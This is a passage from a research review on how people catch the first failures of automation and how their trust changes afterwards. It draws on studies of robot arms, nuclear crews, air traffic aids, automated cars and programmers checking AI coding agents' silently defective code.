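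Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between routine performance and performance after a breakdown when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They did not find a medium degree of automation that avoided this trade-off, which some researchers had hoped existed. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovering by hand matters a lot.

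The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. The researchers also noticed the boundary while looking through the results for patterns, so it needs a separate test.

The disadvantage of more automation may persist after the first failure. General Aviation News (2009) reported an air traffic control study in which the groups with more automation still had lower situation awareness in a further scenario and were slower to detect another failure. The study's author had expected people to become more cautious after one failure.

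### A robot arm and the wrong coordinates

The robot-arm experiment, in which the first failure came after six correct trials, directly tested whether more automation makes the first failure worse. Li, Wickens and colleagues published it in *Human Factors* in 2014. The 36 highly trained participants operated a simulation of the kind of arm that astronauts use on the International Space Station. They had to combine three camera views to move the arm around an obstacle to a target, and they did this by hand, with a guidance line or with an autopilot.

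While the coordinates were correct, people with more automation worked faster and more accurately. The wrong coordinates led towards a table and affected all three groups. The warning that the arm was too close to a hazard also failed, so people had to see for themselves where the arm was going.

Wickens reports that people using the autopilot let the arm hit the table or enter a forbidden zone much more often than people steering by hand. People following the line did so only slightly more often than people steering by hand, though the line had helped them in the earlier trials. This fits the idea that automation becomes riskier when it acts for people instead of informing them. People following the line had to watch the arm because they were still steering it, while people using the autopilot could look elsewhere, and the researchers' model of where people look predicted that they would.

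The experiment was small, with probably about a dozen first failures in each condition. Anyone who looked at the arm could also see the wrong path, so the experiment does not show that a guidance display is safe when its errors are harder to see.

### Trained crews at a nuclear plant

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the operation of nuclear plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. They are wary of using simple tasks to predict how complex systems behave, and they pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues had used people other than students. One of those four used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, which leaves three with experts. Three experiments are too few to settle whether expertise affects the trade-off, though the analysis found that it made no difference.

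Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Eight crews of three worked through four scenarios with a computerised system that helped them carry out procedures and did a different amount of the work in each scenario. During a routine test, a pressure-relief valve stuck open. The faulty valve mattered again after a later disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown, when the crew had to close a separate valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.

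The degree of automation did not reliably affect the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the stuck valve. Their situation awareness was higher with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not, and that an aid that keeps working might well help people manage a fault somewhere else. They also criticised the awareness test, which asked the crews at the end of each scenario how important various measurements had been, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance at the failure, and eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators'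 ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson responded that "automation failure" should cover more than the breakdown of the automated device itself, since accidents often involve a faulty sensor or an unexpected interaction between systems. The *Royal Majesty*'s antenna cable is a good example. But the cable fault gave the autopilot false positions, while the stuck valve stopped the procedure system from moving to its next step, which is a much clearer sign of trouble than the ship's officers had.

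Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used test of situation awareness, joined the dispute in 2024. She accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic automation failure but agreed with the other criticisms. She also argued that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. This is the most serious objection for the question of first failures, because each crew met its first stuck valve under only one of the four degrees of automation. The experiment therefore had eight first encounters, or about two for each degree.

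Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the crews had not just learned the solution, because some found it late and others not at all, even in later scenarios. Those results show that the problem stayed difficult, but people can struggle with a problem they expect. Their answer about the number of crews was stronger. They had added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and again found no reliable difference in speed or performance. The study is reasonable evidence that more automation did not make these crews much worse at handling a recurring fault.

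They also disagreed about whether the crews had competing work. Endsley thought that the crews had only a checklist to work through. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the operators were monitoring the plant and dealing with several accumulating problems at once. If so, a light workload can't explain the missing effect.

Endsley's argument about experts also rests on accidents. She classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from Gawron's review and judged that 58 per cent involved people who were out of the loop. These were experienced crews, so the problem is not confined to students. But a list of accidents leaves out the failures that crews caught and doesn't compare crews who had more automation with crews who had less, so it can't show that a higher degree of automation made failures worse.

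Another nuclear study, *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021), found that more automated procedures lowered workload and kept performance good but reduced situation awareness. The two nuclear studies therefore disagree on how automation affects situation awareness, the link that is supposed to explain the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still an open question how far the effect applies to real work.

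### Showing controllers the altitudes

If people handle failures badly because they don't know what is going on, a better display might help without taking any work away from the automation. Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues tested this with an aid that advises air traffic controllers how to keep two aircraft apart. The aid may recommend a climb or a descent, but a controller's radar screen shows aircraft from above and doesn't picture their height. The researchers gave some controllers an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, along with the recommended manoeuvre.

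Wickens, one of the researchers, describes how 48 people with air traffic control experience worked through several blocks of traffic with an aid that was always right. The aid then recommended a manoeuvre that would have solved one conflict but sent the aircraft too close to another plane. Half of the participants had the side-view display, which showed where the manoeuvre would lead.

In *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) report that the conflict resolution aid improved performance by 13.7 per cent and cut workload by 46.4 per cent compared with working by hand. Performance dropped at the first failure, but the vertical situation display offset the loss by 30 per cent. Participants with the display also gave better answers to questions about aircraft positions. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017)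 found that the aid and the display helped both novices and professional controllers, even when the aid was imperfect.

If the 30 per cent is a share of the loss, most of the loss remained. The result is still encouraging, because the display did not reduce the aid's benefit when the aid was right. Giving controllers more of the work would probably also have made the failure milder, but with less of that benefit.

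### When the simpler aid fails too

In 2025 Vanessa Bowden and colleagues tested whether giving people a simpler aid as well would help them catch the failure of a highly automated system. In a simulated air traffic control task, the simpler aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would come close to it, but left people to resolve the conflicts. The more advanced aid resolved conflicts for them. The 192 participants had one aid or both, and the automation failed only once.

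The researchers compared the share of people who missed the failure in the other groups with the share among people who had only the advanced aid, which failed. The table gives the differences.

| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, against advanced aid only |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Advanced aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Simpler aid only | Simpler aid | 42 points higher |

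When the highlighting stayed correct, it helped people catch the advanced aid's failure and detect it 23.6 seconds sooner. When both aids failed together, people did worse than if they had never had the highlighting. Bowden and colleagues think people had come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look, so they missed a conflict that wasn't highlighted.

The bottom row of the table is a problem for the lumberjack hypothesis. Highlighting a conflict is a lower degree of automation than resolving it, so a failure to highlight should have done less harm, but people missed it far more often than a failure to resolve. In the robot-arm experiment, however, the simpler aid's failure was nearly harmless. One possible reason for the difference is that the wrong orange line led the arm somewhere visibly wrong, while a missing highlight gave people nothing to notice. How visible a failure is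 may therefore matter as much as the degree of automation.

Wickens notes that Trapsilawati's experiments did not include a failure of the simpler support, the side-view display. They are therefore comparable to Bowden's results when the highlighting stayed correct. A display of altitudes may be safer than highlighting, because it leaves the controller to judge whether two aircraft will conflict. But it helps people catch the aid's errors only if its data are right. If the display and the aid use the same altitude readings, one bad reading could make both wrong, as the GPS did with the radar map and the autopilot on the *Royal Majesty*.

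## Failures without a warning, in driving and in work with AI coding agents

An automated car can fail without warning, as the simpler aid did in Vanessa Bowden's air traffic experiment. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, expect silent failures when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it can't recognise, or misreads something on the road. A car can only warn its driver about problems it can detect, so the driver has to notice the rest.

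A failure without a warning can still be easy to see, as when a car steers towards a barricade in plain view. Failures in computer code can be harder to see, because the user sees mainly the code itself, and wrong code can look just like right code. It can be complete and tidy, run without errors and give sensible answers to the examples the user tries.

Wrong code can also pass a test, and a pass is good evidence only if wrong code would probably have failed. Suppose one output in ten is wrong. If a test catches 80 per cent of wrong outputs, an output that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the test catches only 10 per cent, the chance is still about 9 per cent, though the user sees the same passing result.

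### Drivers who did not take over

Dick de Waard and three colleagues published an early experiment on this in *Transportation Human Factors* in 1999. Twenty people drove a simulator by hand and on an automated highway, where cars travelled in close columns and the system controlled their speed. In one run the system failed, and the driver had to take over to avoid ending up a tenth of a metre behind the vehicle in front. Only half of the drivers did so. De Waard's 2018 lecture on automated driving, *Automatisch rijden*, lists the other half under "no response".

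Some drivers who did nothing may not have noticed the failure, while others may have noticed it and waited for the car to slow down. The drivers rated this run as the riskiest, so some evidently recognised the danger, but they gave their ratings after the drive and may not have recognised it at the time.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested a similar emergency in a simulator with 112 people in four groups of 28. Each person was driving the fourth car in a column of five when an emergency called for the hardest possible braking. Without an alarm, about half of the drivers took too long to react. Drivers also braked later when their car had begun to brake moderately by itself, perhaps because it seemed to be dealing with the problem. The automatic braking reduced crashes only in combination with an alarm.

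However, an alert does not guarantee a response. In *Under pressure*, a 2023 simulator study, six drivers took control when an automated car's turn signals stopped working without notice, and nine did so after a failure that the car made explicit. The difference was not statistically significant. Drivers were more likely to resume a word puzzle after the silent failure than after the explicit one. Broken turn signals are a mild problem, though, so a driver could reasonably leave the car in charge.

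Drivers also have to notice hazards that the car has missed. In a study by Rice University and Texas Tech University, 60 people supervised a partially automated car for 40 minutes. According to Electronics360's *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (2019), their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent during the drive, and most failed to notice vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or strayed into their lane. The decline could be an ordinary vigilance decrement, since most of the hazards came after the first failure.

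### How drivers use the time they have

Mole and colleagues measured how quickly people respond when a self-steering car starts to go off course. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds watched a simulated car steer itself round a bend at about 18 miles an hour. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the steering developed an error without any alert, and participants could take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied the size of the error. If nobody acted, the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds in the most severe of the four failures they repeated, and in 9.6 seconds in the mildest.

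When the drivers had only the car to supervise, they always took over before it left the lane. In the whole experiment, they went off the road after taking over in only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent.

However, the drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond for each extra second they had before the car would leave the road. A driver with 2.2 seconds available typically took over after about 1.1 seconds, and a driver with 4.7 seconds after about 2.7. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers accumulate evidence of an error until they have enough to act, so a small error has to continue for longer than a large one before they respond. Drivers therefore use up much of the extra time that a gentle failure gives them, though they still take over with more time to spare than in a severe one.

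In half of the trials, the drivers also listened for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters. This delayed their response by only about a tenth of a second, but their first steering correction was about 12 per cent smaller, even after the researchers accounted for the delay. The result agrees with Wickens and Kessel's 1980 finding about mental arithmetic.

Mole and colleagues' drivers had good reason to expect errors. The steering had an error in all 192 trials that each driver completed, though some were too small to matter, so almost none was a first failure. The simulator also had no traffic and few visual distractions, and the researchers treat their predictions as a best case for real roads. For a failure that would take the car off the road in two seconds, they predicted that drivers would leave the lane 1.3 per cent of the time, or 4.4 per cent with the listening task.

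They then estimated what would happen if drivers were a second slower to react, which is about the difference earlier research had found between people who did not expect a request to take over and people who had already had one. With the extra second, the model predicted that more than three quarters of failures would take the car out of its lane on a typical British rural bend at 60 miles an hour or a motorway bend at 70. The estimate extrapolates a long way from a simulator at 18 miles an hour, and it just adds the delay to the practised drivers' times. But it explains how people can be good at catching steering failures they expect and still be in serious trouble at the first one.

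### A barricade on the fifth drive

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied a failure that came after a longer period without errors. Their simulated car controlled steering and speed in city traffic, but the driver remained responsible for watching the road. Each person drove for 25 minutes on five occasions, one or two days apart. For 22 drivers, the system handled everything correctly until near the end of the fifth drive. The car then approached a construction barricade in its lane. A sign 50 metres before the barricade reduced the speed limit to 10 kilometres an hour. The system did not slow down or change lanes, and its display still showed that it was active.

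Another 23 drivers experienced the same silent failure after they had already taken over many times in response to warnings. In every drive, their system reached five limits, for example at a difficult left turn or in heavy rain. Each time, it displayed a message and sounded a signal four seconds before it switched off.

| Response to the barricade | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
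|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the speed sign | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 (36%) | 4 (17%) |
| Collided | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |

The drivers in the top row were late by the researchers' standard, but not all of them were in danger. They had broken the temporary speed limit but still had up to 5.8 seconds before the barricade. A better measure of danger is how many came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. More than a third of the drivers with a clean record did, although Nkusi and colleagues considered the failure controllable for attentive drivers.

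The car also warned drivers if they looked away from the road for five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any half-minute. Drivers in both groups spent about 20 per cent of the time looking away, and this share did not change reliably over the five drives. Among drivers with a clean record, single glances away seemed to become longer, though the researchers did not test this statistically. In the fifth drive the glances became shorter again. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that these drivers knew it was their last session and expected something to happen, which would have made the failure easier to catch than on an ordinary commute.

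In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, drivers who had met announced limits trusted the system less and reacted sooner to the barricade. A randomly chosen driver from this group would have reacted sooner than one from the other group about 67 per cent of the time, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 51 to 84 per cent). The researchers did not know beforehand whether announced limits would help, because such limits might remind drivers that the system is fallible or teach them to wait for a warning. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers probably learned to wait for a warning from their loud GPS failures.

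These drivers had to take the wheel and deal with traffic each time the system reached a limit, so they had regular practice at taking over as well as a reason to expect problems.

The study recorded only three collisions among 45 drivers, too few to conclude much from. Most participants were young men. The researchers ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart instead of assigning people at random, and 64 per cent of the first group had been in a driving simulator study before, against 35 per cent of the second. Each driver met only one silent failure, and nobody approached the barricade while driving by hand. The results therefore don't show whether a second failure would have been easier to handle, or how many of the near-collisions were due to the automation.

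### Programmers and code that passed its checks

An AI coding agent is a program that writes and edits code in response to requests in ordinary language. Its user has much more time than a driver to notice a failure, but may see few signs of one if the code looks right. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked less once a tool had done good work, and several had realised this only when something went wrong. One recalled that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

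The researchers then asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it wrote code with a silent defect, which passed an automatic check that the programmer had to run before handing over the work. In the other two it made a visible error, so the check failed and a comment explained the problem. The programmers could read and edit the code, try their own examples, and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

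The programmers did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each type per round. The researchers varied the order between people and, after the first round, showed everyone how their solutions had done. The programmers fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 per cent). One other task in the second round had no usable outcome.

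Programmers were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had found and fixed the defect, so their confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether the code was right. Seeing the results of the first round didn't reliably change their confidence.

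The programmers had little reason to be so confident in code that passed the check. Correct code and code with silent defects were equally common and both passed, so code that passed the first time had an even chance of being wrong. The programmers did not know the odds, but they knew the check was limited.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. People also spent longer on tasks in which they spotted the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the others. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference does not prove that working more slowly helps people find defects.

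Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who already used AI agents a lot did no better than the rest. If experience with agents made people better at supervising them, these users should have done at least somewhat better.

A long record of success can't explain these misses. Before the first silent defect, participants had seen the agent succeed in a practice exercise and at most one real task, and some had also just seen it fail. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about silent failures and provides little evidence on how a long run of success affects whether users notice the first failure. It also had no comparison group writing the code by hand, and such a group might have overlooked the same cases.

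### The ignored refunds

One task was to write code that calculated each club member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations, so it ignored them instead of subtracting them. If a member had been charged $40 and then refunded $40, the code would have given a total of $40 instead of zero.

A programmer might rerun the example in the instructions, or ask the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. Either check could miss the defect, because neither requires anyone to think about refunds. Across all the silent defects, programmers did only general checks like these in 23 tasks and relied on the automatic check alone in six more. These 29 tasks account for two thirds of the misses.

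Another programmer might test the code on a list with a cancelled charge. This is a sensible test, since the instructions require the code to handle cancellations, but the code passes it. In five tasks, programmers tested a relevant risk that was unrelated to the defect.

A programmer who enters a $40 charge and a $40 refund will see a total of $40, but still has to realise that the total should be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence that exposed a defect but did not realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

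| Furthest point reached, all silent defects | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

The refund defect was the easiest of the six, and nine of 12 people fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, although average confidence on that task was 4.1 out of 5. Refunds are an obvious thing to test because the instructions mention them. To find the timetable defect, a programmer had to think of testing two classes where one began exactly when the other ended.

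Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first Berlin experiment had opened the readings that refuted it. The programmers more often failed earlier, before they had any evidence to misread. The students had learned which gauges to check, but the programmers had to devise a test themselves.

Some programmers asked the agent to write the tests. This can work if the programmer understands what the tests cover, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. The tests would then pass even though the code was wrong, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot agreed with the GPS because it took its position from the GPS.

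The programmers went beyond the automatic check in about 91 per cent of tasks in both rounds, but their checks were more useful in the second. They produced evidence of the defect in 57 per cent of tasks, up from 42 per cent. They also interpreted the evidence better, recognising the defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

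This looks like a first-failure effect in the performance sense, because people handled the second silent defect better than the first. But between the two defects, the researchers had told them which of their solutions were wrong. One participant concluded that the tasks might contain traps and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The improvement could have come from expecting errors, knowing what they look like, or becoming more familiar with the work.

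### How long renewed checking lasted

Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046) in a test that allowed for each person contributing more than one task, and it remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but that a single success may undo the effect.

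The 11 tasks came from only six people, however, and the researchers call the result suggestive. They also found no overall benefit from a visible failure. Programmers fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects before the visible failure in the same round, and 40 per cent of those after it.

The low figure of 1 in 11 is hard to explain only by people becoming more careful after a visible failure and then losing that extra care after one task, because their success rate should then have returned to its usual level of about 39 per cent. Perhaps a correct result straight after a failure reassures people so much that they check less than they would have without the failure. Differences between the six people, or chance, could also account for much of the drop. The 39 per cent is not a clean baseline either, because everyone had seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

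In the Berlin simulation, by contrast, the extra checking after an early wrong diagnosis lasted for the whole session, and the final error was of the same kind as the first. In the coding experiment, the automatic check caught the visible failures, which were a different kind of error from the silent defects. A programmer could reasonably have learned to fix whatever the check flagged and trust the rest. This would explain why renewed checking lasted in one setting and not in the other, but nobody has tested it.

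### Seconds on the road, minutes at a desk

A driver and a programmer can both miss a silent failure, but for different reasons. The driver can get information without relying on the car's computer, because a barricade is visible through the windscreen whatever the car's display shows. A driver who looks up in time will usually know what is wrong and what to do. The hard part is watching the road and acting within a few seconds.

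The programmers had no fixed deadline, but the evidence they needed usually did not exist until they ran the right test. They had to work out how the code might be wrong, choose an example that would expose the error, and know the correct answer, so having time helped only if they used it well. Nearly all of them did some extra checking, so a general reminder to be careful would probably have changed little.

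The failure rates don't show which of the two jobs is harder, because the researchers in Munich chose a conspicuous obstacle, while the coding researchers deliberately chose defects that would pass the check. The programmers were working on short exercises that some of them considered unimportant, and they might check code for a real customer more carefully.

The two settings also differ in how soon people learn of a miss. A driver who fails to notice a barricade finds out within seconds, while a programmer who hands the refund code to an agent may not find out about a mistake until a member complains about a bill.

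## How trust changes after the first noticed failure

A driver who has hit a barricade, or a programmer whose customer has complained about a bill, now knows that the system can be wrong and should trust it less. But one error is only one piece of evidence, and a user can overreact or underreact to it.

### How far one failure should lower trust

Laplace's rule, which puts the chance that the next output is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes, also works for a record that contains failures. The estimate is then the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of outputs plus two. For a user who checks every output, the estimate changes as follows.

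| What the user sees | Estimated chance that the next output is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 successes | 4.5% |
| Then a first failure | 8.7% |
| Then 21 more successes | 4.5% |
| Then a second failure | 6.7% |

The first failure nearly doubles the estimated failure rate, while the second raises it by about half. By this benchmark, a careful user should react more strongly to the first, so the first-failure effect on trust can be reasonable.

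A failure should also count for much more than a success. After 20 successes, one more success lowers the estimated failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points, because the user expected it. A failure raises the estimate by 4.2 points, about 21 times as much.

Users who know more about a system beforehand should adjust their trust less after a failure. For the airline pilot whose prior knowledge was equivalent to having seen one failure in 100 uses, a failure after 20 successes raises the estimated failure rate from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The estimate still roughly doubles, and the pilot needs 119 more successes to bring it back to 0.8 per cent.

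The benchmark applies to an estimated failure rate, but experimenters measure trust with ratings, and a 6 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular rate. The benchmark can therefore show whether people's reactions have roughly the right shape, but not whether a drop of half a point is too large. It also doesn't allow for failures that cluster, as they did on the *Royal Majesty*. If something has broken, it makes sense to stop relying on the system until someone repairs it.

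### Trust from one trial to the next

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the first experiments to follow trust over time, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle summarise in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Over three days, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose two pumps and heater they could control by hand or leave to the automation. A pump responded wrongly on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust ratings rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell a long way after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled each rating from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Part of each rating carried over to the next, so a fault continued to lower trust after the pump had recovered.

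Two faults in so many trials can't show much about how people weigh failures against successes, so Yang and colleagues gave people many more faults. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen. An aid recommended one of the two, and participants chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale converted to 0–100. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group.

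| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice moved trust about three times as far as right advice. This isn't clearly a bias, although researchers call it a negativity bias. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time gives four correct answers for each wrong one. For a user's estimate of its reliability to settle at the true rate, one failure has to lower the estimate as much as four successes raise it. The corresponding ratio is about 2.3 for an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, and 9 for one that is right 90 per cent. A ratio of three is towards the lower, more forgiving end of that range.

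Under the benchmark, the ratio should have been larger for the more reliable aids, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. Final trust was still higher for the more reliable aids, at 57, 74 and 82 for the three groups, because people with a less reliable aid had experienced more failures. The averages combine the first failure with as many as 11 later ones, so they don't show whether the first affected trust differently.

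In the 2010 life-support experiment, where the first failure occurred on its own, a single error after 20 correct diagnoses lowered students' trust to slightly below its starting point. By Laplace's rule, trust should have fallen only to its level after nine or ten correct diagnoses.

Yang's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without that information, trust may not change. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never in the opening conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a helpful record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time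 and one with an unhelpful record 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been right 38 per cent.

The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing between two options. People therefore had little chance of spotting the chatbot's mistakes by themselves, and those in the groups without feedback probably noticed few of the several failures they met. *Under pressure*, the driving-simulator study, is consistent with this. An explicit failure, a ransomware attack, lowered drivers' trust more than a silent failure of the turn signals, which drivers can easily overlook.

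### Drivers after a failure

People use an automated car for more than one drive, so it matters whether trust lost on one drive comes back on the next. Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, had 122 students take seven drives in a simulated car that steered and braked by itself. They rated their trust on a 24-item questionnaire after each drive. On the fourth drive, the car came to construction in its lane. For some students the car avoided it, for others it sounded a tone about six seconds beforehand as a signal to take over, and for the rest it did nothing.

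Trust rose over the first three drives. It then fell in the two groups whose car had not handled the construction work and stayed level in the group whose car had. It rose again afterwards but levelled off in the last two drives, below its level before the incident. *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems* (2020), a short published version of the study, contrasts this repeated measurement with the usual practice of measuring trust only before and after, which would have missed the rise and most of the recovery.

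The request to take over and the unannounced failure lowered trust by amounts that did not differ significantly, although 98 per cent of the students who got the request avoided a crash, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. The request showed that the car can't handle construction work but can detect this in time, whereas the unannounced failure showed that the absence of a request is little assurance that the car can cope. A well-calibrated driver would therefore draw different conclusions from the two events, even if both lowered their opinion of how the car drives.

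Mishler's students may have drawn different conclusions that the questionnaire didn't detect. Their trust dropped numerically more after the unannounced failure, and a further test could not establish that the two drops were equal. The students who received the request got no explanation for it and may have taken it for a malfunction. Earlier studies found no loss of trust from such requests, but they measured trust only after drivers had received several, by which time it could have recovered.

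Trust can also recover completely. In two simulator experiments published in 2019, drivers rated their trust in an automated car on a seven-point scale after each time it overtook on a motorway. Halfway through, some drivers' cars malfunctioned, signalled the fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In one group of 11, who had never seen this happen and had no explanation of what might cause it, average trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1. It returned to almost 5.6 after the next overtaking manoeuvre and reached 6.0 by the end. Drivers whose car never malfunctioned did not end up significantly more trusting. Drivers probably forgive a fault much more easily when the car announces it and deals with it safely than when it sends them into a construction site.

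In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied a more alarming fault. Their 40 drivers could watch YouTube while the car drove itself along a motorway, and they answered a question about their trust eight times during each drive. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. In the group whose swerves came early, trust fell immediately, was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and eventually recovered fully.

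These drivers also looked at the road more after the failure, but this extra monitoring soon faded, while their trust was still recovering. The Berlin students kept checking more even after their trust had recovered. This may be because the drivers could feel that the swerve had stopped, whereas a student looking at a new diagnosis had no sign that the aid had stopped failing.

Trust sometimes recovers when it shouldn't. *Do Mistakes Matter?*, a 2024 study of robots that help people bathe and eat, measured trust three times during a session with the bathing robot. Trust fell when the robot first made errors, then returned almost to its original level although the errors continued. Under Laplace's rule, a user who keeps seeing errors has no reason to return to the trust they had before the first one. Perhaps people found the mistakes less serious than they had feared, which would be a reason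 to accept the robot but not to think it more reliable.

### Early and late errors

Under Laplace's rule, the timing of an error affects how much trust falls at that point but not its final level. Suppose two users each see a system handle 14 cases and get one wrong. If the first user sees the error on the third case, their estimated chance of failure jumps from 25 to 40 per cent. If the second sees it on the thirteenth, their estimate rises only from 7 to 13 per cent, because they have already seen 12 correct cases. After all 14 cases, both should put the chance of failure at 12.5 per cent, since each has seen 13 successes and one failure.

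Experiments on timing have produced several different answers.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on people's use of a predictive algorithm after a large error. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw 14 images that a classifier had labelled. For most participants, one label was a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point.

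| Study | What the researchers measured | Early error | Late error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahr and colleagues | Trust and reliance over 14 cases | Both fell, then recovered | Trust fell and recovered; no significant drop in reliance |
| *When Algorithms Err* | Reliance over time | Large, lasting drop | Smaller, temporary drop |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Trust just before and after the failure | Fell by 31% | Fell by 35% |
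| Freel and colleagues | Trust once, after all 14 images | 3.11 out of 5 | 3.01 out of 5 |

Ebinger and colleagues explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether an early or a late failure damages trust more. If researchers ask about trust only at the end, a late error looks worse because trust has had no time to recover. Adding up all the ratings taken during the session makes an early error look worse, because more of the ratings fall in the period when trust is low. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing ratings from just before and just after the failure, and they found no significant difference between early and late failures. But all their drivers had already taken two drives, one of them with small swerves, so even the "early" failure came after half an hour's experience.

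Freel and colleagues, like Kahr and colleagues, found that one error lowers trust even when everything else is right, and that trust often recovers after an early error. One participant in Freel's study described going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" after the classifier got its first image wrong and the rest right. Kahr and colleagues found late errors less damaging than early ones, while Freel and colleagues found them more damaging. However, Kahr's participants gave ratings throughout, while those in Freel's study who saw the error last gave their only rating straight afterwards. This difference in timing may entirely explain the apparent disagreement.

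The strongest evidence that early errors are especially damaging concerns reliance. In Kahr's experiment, reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and in *When Algorithms Err* the loss persisted. The benchmark doesn't justify a lasting loss, because later successes should make up the difference. But when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, the timing of the error no longer mattered much.

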